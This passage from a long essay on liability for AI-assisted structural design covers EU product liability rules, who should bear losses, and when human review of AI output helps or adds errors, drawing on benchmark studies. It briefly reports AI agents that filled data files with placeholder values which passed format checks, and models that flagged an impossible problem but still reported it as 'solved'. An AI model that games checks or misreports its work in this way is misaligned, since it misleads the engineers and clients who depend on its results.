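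The visitor would not need to prove carelessness if the tool counted as a defective product. In Great Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable without fault, but Parliament wrote it with physical goods in mind, and it is unclear whether it covers software supplied online. American law varies between states. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products because they are technical tools. It also suggested that software that fails to do its job might be like a chart. A beam tool seems much closer to a chart than to an encyclopedia.

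### The European Union's new rules

The European Union has settled much of this question for its member states. The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), also called the new Product Liability Directive or Directive 2024/2853, makes software a product, whether customers install it or use it online. The maker of an AI system is liable for harm that a defect causes, even if the maker was not careless. If the supplier built its beam tool on another company's language model and the defect is in the model, an injured person can claim against both companies.

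Suppose the building is in Croatia, the supplier started selling the tool in 2027, and the beam fails in 2030. Several of the supplier's arguments would no longer work:

- The licence cannot limit what the supplier owes the visitor.
- The engineer's failure to check the beam does not reduce the supplier's liability to him, though national law may let the supplier recover part of the money from her firm.
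- Warnings are not enough to make a defective product safe, and the supplier must allow for foreseeable misuse, including lapses of concentration.

The visitor still has to prove that the tool was defective, that he suffered harm and that the defect caused it. But once he has made a plausible case, a court can order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the tool was defective if the supplier refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, he only has to show that a defect, or its link to his injury, is likely. He does not have to explain how the model works. The supplier can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

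The supplier's best argument may be that its tool only gave the engineer information, such as "IPE 330, 81%". The directive does not count information, such as the content of an e-book, as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the old directive, that a wrong health tip did not make a newspaper a defective product. The argument is weaker for a program whose purpose is to calculate a safe beam, but courts have not yet decided the question. The argument would probably fail if the tool sent a file straight to the fabricator's cutting machine, because the directive counts files that control machinery as products. The engineering firm might then count as the file's manufacturer and be liable even if it was not at fault.

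The directive protects people rather than companies, and it excludes purely financial loss and damage to property used only for work. English negligence law covers more business losses, but it has a similar gap for defects in the building itself. In *Murphy v Brentwood District Council* (1990), the House of Lords held that the cost of repairing such a defect is a financial loss that the owner usually cannot recover through a negligence claim.

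| Loss | Negligence claim in England against the engineer's firm | Claim in an EU country against the supplier under the new directive |
|---|---|---|
| The visitor's broken leg and lost earnings | Yes | Yes |
| The visitor's laptop, which he uses for work and at home | Yes | Yes |
| Stock belonging to the company that overloaded the floor | Yes, less a share for its own fault | No |
| Repairs to the floor, if a company owns the building | Usually not, unless a contract covers them | No |
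| Strengthening the beam before it fails | Usually not, unless a contract covers it | No |

The directive's time limit is a bigger problem for buildings. A claim normally expires ten years after the supplier puts the product on the market. That is reasonable for a household appliance, but people use buildings for much longer. If the Croatian beam failed after twelve years, as the English one did, the visitor could claim nothing from the supplier under the directive. The limit extends to 25 years only for injuries that are slow to appear, such as some diseases. In England a person can generally bring a negligence claim within three years of being injured, however old the building is.

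The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary. Older tools remain under the 1985 directive, although a substantial update can make a tool count as a new product. An injured person generally can't use a directive against a private company until national law has adopted it, and some countries are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having finished. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) reports that Austria had only a ministry's draft, and that Bulgaria's government had not sent its draft to parliament by 27 November. Nicolas (2026) wrote in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* on 1 December that Germany's new law would cover apps, other software and AI systems from 9 December. Northern Ireland must also adopt the directive, according to CMS's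 *Transposition Time Updates*, but the rest of the United Kingdom need not.

The national laws will differ. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that drafts differed on points including the "development risk defence". This protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, and the directive lets countries restrict it. The supplier of the beam tool could hardly use this defence, because any structural engineer could have discovered that the tool left out load factors.

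The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, including claims by businesses and claims against companies that use AI rather than make it. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so a claim that an engineering firm used AI carelessly still depends on national law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU's AI Act was enough. But the AI Act mainly regulates how companies build and use AI, rather than giving someone injured by a faulty design a right to compensation.

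### Who should pay

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For an AI-assisted design, who that is depends on the error. Suppose 500 firms use the tool to design 100,000 beams a year. A one-minute estimate for each beam costs £2 of an engineer's time, or £200,000 a year. The supplier might be able to add an automatic check for missing load factors at a cost of £50,000. Engineers would still need to make estimates to find other errors, but the supplier could remove this one for every customer. It has little reason to do so if its liability is capped at one year's fee.

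Other errors are easier for the engineer to prevent. No supplier can know that an architect has changed a balcony from timber to stone and forgotten to update the drawings, but an engineer can find out with a phone call. When neither party could reasonably have prevented the harm, as with the hollow in the warehouse wall, it makes more sense to ask who can spread the loss. A supplier with thousands of customers could do so by adding a small amount to each licence fee, while the injured tenant has no way to spread it.

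Schneier thinks the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of the person or organisation that deploys it. A company that hires a human writer is liable for the writer's mistakes, so it should not escape liability by replacing the writer with a program. Otherwise, companies would have a reason to replace careful people with unreliable software. This is a good argument for holding the engineer's firm liable to the visitor. The firm chose the tool, was paid for the design and is much easier for the visitor to find than the supplier.

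The comparison with human agents works less well once the visitor has been compensated. An employer can retrain or dismiss a careless employee, but an engineering firm can't repair a supplier's model. If only the firm were liable, a small firm could pay the full cost of a fault that the supplier could have fixed for all its customers. It would be better to let the visitor claim from the firm first and let the firm recover a fair share from the supplier, and to prevent licence terms from reducing that share to almost nothing. The firm should still bear part of the loss when its own engineer could easily have found the error, since it would otherwise have less reason to check.

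Some reformers would rather regulate AI developers before harm occurs than rely on compensation afterwards. In the United States, NSPE wants AI developers to meet licensed engineers' standards where public safety is at stake, with the same standard of care for upgrades as for the original launch. That would help with a beam tool whose supplier can replace the model overnight. Sharma (2025), in *AI’s Hippocratic Oath*, proposes that the United States require a licence for anyone who builds commercial AI products. Licensed AI engineers would write technical and ethical standards for each field, police themselves and risk losing their livelihoods if they fell short. Sharma's example is the rush to build medical AI during the Covid-19 pandemic. Developers produced hundreds of tools within months, some in four weeks. Reviewers found basic errors and concluded that none of the tools were ready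 for patients. Under Sharma's plan, such errors in a life-or-death product would be malpractice.

Licensing AI developers could give them the standing to refuse to release an unsafe tool, and would give courts a professional standard for judging their work. But AI developers have no rules for how much testing a model needs that are as settled as the codes that define a safe beam for structural engineers. Hundreds of people may also contribute to a language model, and few of them know whether anyone will use it to design floors. A narrower rule would be easier to apply. It could require the supplier of a structural design tool to have a licensed structural engineer approve the test results before each release, and to carry enough insurance to pay for the errors that get through. That engineer would need the time and authority to reject a release.

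## Whether accountability still matters when the program is more reliable

Suppose testing before each release worked so well that suppliers sold only beam tools that made fewer mistakes than the engineers who check them. An engineer who reviewed the output would sometimes change a beam that was already right, and her review could make buildings less safe. The tenants would then have a better reason to feel safe if the tool's design went straight to the steel fabricator. This seriously challenges P2, the premise that depending on a building is well founded only if someone is accountable for the work.

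### When review adds errors

Let a be the share of the program's outputs that are wrong, d the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and f the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overrules. After her review, the share of wrong results is:

a(1 − d) + (1 − a)f

The first term is the errors she misses and the second is the errors she adds. Suppose she catches half of the errors and wrongly overrules 2% of the correct outputs. If the program is wrong 10% of the time, the result is:

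0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.068

Her review cuts the error rate from 10% to 6.8%. If the program is wrong only 1% of the time, the result is:

0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0248

Now her review raises the error rate from 1% to about 2.5%. In every thousand outputs she removes five errors and adds about twenty. Review lowers the error rate only when:

a > f / (d + f)

With these figures the threshold is 0.02 / 0.52, or about 3.8%.

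The calculation assumes that every output is either right or wrong, that the engineer fixes every error she catches, and that all errors are equally serious. It also treats d and f as fixed, although both probably depend on the program. People who have seen hundreds of correct results look less closely, so d may fall as the program improves. They may also overrule it less often, which would lower f. If the engineer ends up approving everything, both are zero and her review has no effect.

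Skitka's cockpit experiment allows a rough estimate of the threshold, the program's error rate above which human checking improves accuracy. On average, the students with the aid responded correctly to 5.7 of its 12 failures and wrongly to 5 of the 88 events where it was right, which puts the threshold at about 11%. The aid was wrong on 12% of events, so the students improved accuracy only slightly, from 88% to 88.7%.

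In structural design f should be lower, because a disagreement about a beam has a definite answer. If the engineer prevents nine in ten of her false corrections by recalculating before she overrules the tool, f falls to 0.2% and the threshold falls to about 0.4%.

### People, programs and the two together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people working alone, AI working alone and the two together. It reported the differences in Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary. People with AI beat people alone by 0.64, but they did worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23. The combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better than people, but it beat both by 0.46 where people were better than the AI.

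Two of the tasks, from a single study, show how much the people matter:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI was wrong 27% of the time in both tasks, so the difference came from d and f. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are better at deciding when to trust their own judgement. An engineer checking a floor beam is probably like the people looking at birds, but if she is checking a wind simulation she could not have run herself, she may be more like the people reading hotel reviews.

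*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an October 2026 update by the same researchers, covers 420 papers on generative AI and hardly overlaps with the earlier set. As before, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers had not tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. Combinations tended to do better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This finding is exploratory, but a design office could apply it by having the engineer establish the loads and the tool size ordinary beams.

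*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) attributes the pessimistic 2024 average to too little attention to human learning. Engineers use a tool for years, so they could learn where it fails, but only if they find out which beams it got wrong.

Experts can also be wrong where the program is right. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. The best agent, running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3 each. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions.

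A reviewer who could overrule the program would have replaced those right answers with wrong ones. But the disagreements also exposed mistakes the experts had missed. Comparing two independent answers was useful because the researchers investigated the differences instead of assuming the human answer was right.

### How often programs err in structural design

Whether programs have passed the threshold at which review does harm depends on the task. They are very good at textbook mechanics. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (Yang and Wang, 2026), four models solved all 52 standard problems. But a program with a true error rate of 3.8% would still solve all 52 about 13% of the time, so a perfect score on a test of this size doesn't show that review would do harm.

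Yang and Wang also set 30 problems that described impossible situations. In one, a gauge showed the end of a beam moving down when the mechanics required it to lift. GPT-6 Astra and two other models rejected all 30. Three other recent models together failed to reject 12 of 90. All 12 replies mentioned the flaw but still gave the problem's status as "solved", and in 11 of them the model had answered a corrected version. An engineer reading the reply would see the warning, but software that read only the status would miss it and could pass the numbers to a fabricator.

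Complete jobs are harder than single problems. *StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI models on 50 standard structural analysis jobs. In each job, the AI had to interpret a request, build an analysis model, run it and report the results. Every step succeeded in 22.0% of attempts with general-purpose guidance and in 82.9% with a workflow designed for structural engineering. The best model reached 97.3% with that workflow. Its 2.7% error rate is already below the 3.8% threshold, although these were controlled jobs with clear requests.

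The models were also much less consistent than the averages suggest. With the specialised workflow, they succeeded on all three attempts in only 67.3% of cases, so the same request could work once and fail the next time. The success rate fell to 53.2% when the models had to reconstruct a structure from an image or a drawing file.

Programs do worst when they have to change a design. *CivilCADBench* (Zheng, Wu et al., 2026) tested them on real drawings of bridges and tunnels. GPT-6 Astra answered more than 93% of questions correctly, but when it had to adapt a sheet to new dimensions, it got only 48% of the changed values right. On one bridge support, it miscalculated the length of one set of reinforcing bars and left another set unchanged, which made all the totals wrong. The test compares the output with the original designers' files and does not check whether the structure would stand up.

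It would be well worth having a reviewer check drawings like those, though perhaps only for a short time, because the models are improving. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59.8 out of 100 at redrawing a single page, and its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 90.4.

### Trust that rests on tests or proof

People already depend on machines, such as modern lifts, whose individual actions nobody reviews. If a lift car descends too fast, a mechanical device makes its brakes grip the guide rails. Passengers have good reason to trust the lift, because engineers have tested the design and lifts have a long safety record. In Britain the installer of a new lift must declare that it meets the safety requirements, and a competent person must normally examine a workplace passenger lift every six months. The installer, the examiner and the building's owner can all be held to account, although none of them is involved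 in individual journeys.

Automatic landing systems let airliners land in fog too thick for a pilot to land by eye. Under European and American guidance for large airliners, a catastrophic system failure must be likely to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can establish that by test flights alone, since 95% confidence would require about three billion hours without a failure. Manufacturers therefore combine tests with analysis of how each part could fail, and add backup channels that can take over.

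During an automatic landing in fog, the captain remains legally responsible for the flight but cannot check each movement of the controls. The captain can still judge whether conditions suit the system and whether to abandon the landing. In 2011 a Singapore Airlines Boeing 777 ran off the runway at Munich during an automatic landing, after a departing aircraft disturbed the radio signal guiding it. The weather was good enough for an ordinary approach, so controllers were not keeping other aircraft clear of the signal. The system was therefore being used outside the conditions that made it reliable, and people are responsible for deciding when to use it.

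A beam tool could earn the same kind of confidence, but the evidence would apply only to the version tested. In three runs of Yang and Wang's test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 impossible problems. In a new round that began about a day later, with the same prompts and the same reported model name, it rejected 12. The researchers could not tell whether the supplier had changed the model or its answers vary that much.

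Mathematics offers stronger grounds for trust than testing does. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules of logic. Chandra and colleagues list the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, among those that AI agents have solved, and OpenAI released a formal proof with its solution in September 2026. Once a reliable checker has accepted a proof, readers can depend on it without knowing who or what wrote it, so P2 is false for mathematics of this kind. People are still responsible for the checker and for ensuring that the statement it verified expresses the question mathematicians meant to ask.

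Similar software could prove that every beam on a floor satisfies the Eurocode's strength formula for the stated loads, which would have exposed the missing load factors. But the software could not prove that the balcony has a timber deck, because it works from a description of the building, and the architect may have changed the building since that description was written.

### Rare errors with large costs

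The review calculation counts a needlessly heavy beam and a dangerously weak one as one error each, which is a poor assumption for buildings. The earlier costs were £20,000 to fix a weak beam and £20 to check a beam, and an unnecessary increase in size might cost £100 in steel. In this example, the tool designs 1,000 beams and makes ten of them too weak. The engineer catches five of the ten, which saves £100,000. She also makes about twenty sound beams heavier than they need to be, which costs about £2,000, and her time costs £20,000.

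Her review is clearly worthwhile, even though there are more errors after it than before. With these invented figures, it stops being worthwhile only when fewer than about one beam in 450 is wrong before she reviews them. The result would change if her false corrections sometimes made beams weaker.

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that where rare errors are extremely damaging, it can be worth including a person even if the AI is more accurate on average, provided the person actually reduces those errors. This is hard to achieve because the rarer an error is, the less likely a reviewer is to be looking for it.

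### The brief, the acceptable risk and the people who get hurt

A program can only be reliable at a task that somebody has defined. *Buildrix* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with engineers on eight jobs in building engineering, none of them structural, such as predicting when rooms would be occupied and controlling energy use. The agents averaged 78 out of 100 and the engineers 84, but the agents needed a clear brief. They averaged 27 when they worked from the engineers' original requests, and 75 on the same jobs after an AI reviewer had questioned the engineers until every requirement was clear.

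Part of that gain came only from presentation, because many agents had done reasonable work but delivered it in the wrong format. More worryingly, in nine runs, agents that could not reach the weather data they needed filled the files with placeholder values. Those files passed the format checks and earned half marks, so somebody still had to decide what counted as a finished job.

Somebody also has to decide how safe a building must be. For ordinary buildings, the Eurocodes aim for a notional chance of structural failure of about 7 in 100,000 over 50 years. A program can calculate whether a beam meets that target, but the target is a judgement about how much money to spend on preventing deaths. The people who will live with the risk can reasonably ask who made that judgement and why. Chandra and colleagues found something similar in physics, where people were still needed to choose worthwhile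 problems and change direction when one proved too hard. They expect this may change. A future program might write a better brief than most clients do, but it still would not have the authority to accept a risk on the tenants' behalf.

Greater reliability also would not change what society owes to people who are hurt. Suppose buildings designed by engineers would injure ten tenants in a decade and buildings designed by a program would injure one. That tenant would still need an explanation and compensation, even though nine other injuries were avoided. Someone has to be accountable to him, but it could be the engineering firm or the supplier rather than a person who reviewed the beam.

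This weakens P5, the claim that it is fair to hold the professional responsible for the program's errors. Suppose a firm has good evidence that its engineers make the tool's designs worse when they change them, and tells them not to overrule it. It would be unfair to blame an engineer for a faulty beam that she was not allowed to change. She should answer for the loads she entered, and the people who chose, tested and monitored the tool should answer for the design it produced from them. If her seal made her responsible for both, she would become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for errors she was not allowed to correct.

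### One error in many buildings

Even a program that makes fewer mistakes than engineers could cause larger disasters. Suppose 100 engineers each design a building, and each has an independent 1% chance of making a serious mistake. On average one building will be faulty, and the chance of five or more is about 0.3%. Now suppose one program designs all 100, with a 1% chance of a fault that affects every building. The average is still one faulty building, but there is a 1% chance that all 100 are faulty. A heavy snowfall could then put them all at risk in the same week, and there might not be enough engineers and contractors to strengthen them in time.

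A second model can check the first, but it cannot catch a mistake that both make. An engineer has the same problem if she checks a design using loads from the tool's output. If the tool gets 1% of designs wrong and the checker misses a tenth of those errors, one design in 1,000 is faulty and goes undetected. If the checker shares half of the tool's errors and misses a tenth of the rest, the rate rises to about one in 180.

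Models from different companies sometimes make the same mistakes. On one of the physics problems, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the Chinese model GLM 5.3 both used formulas for five dimensions for a question about four. When Chandra and colleagues removed internet access, those two models and DeepSeek's all calculated lengths where the problem called for areas. Vaccaro and colleagues used AI agents to collect the data for their update and a model from another company to audit samples of the work. They warn that the agents and the auditing model could make similar errors.

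Engineers make some of the same mistakes too, because they learn from the same textbooks and follow the same codes. But they work in different firms with different habits, and each brings her own reasons for doubt to a project. If most firms bought the same tool, much of that variety would disappear.
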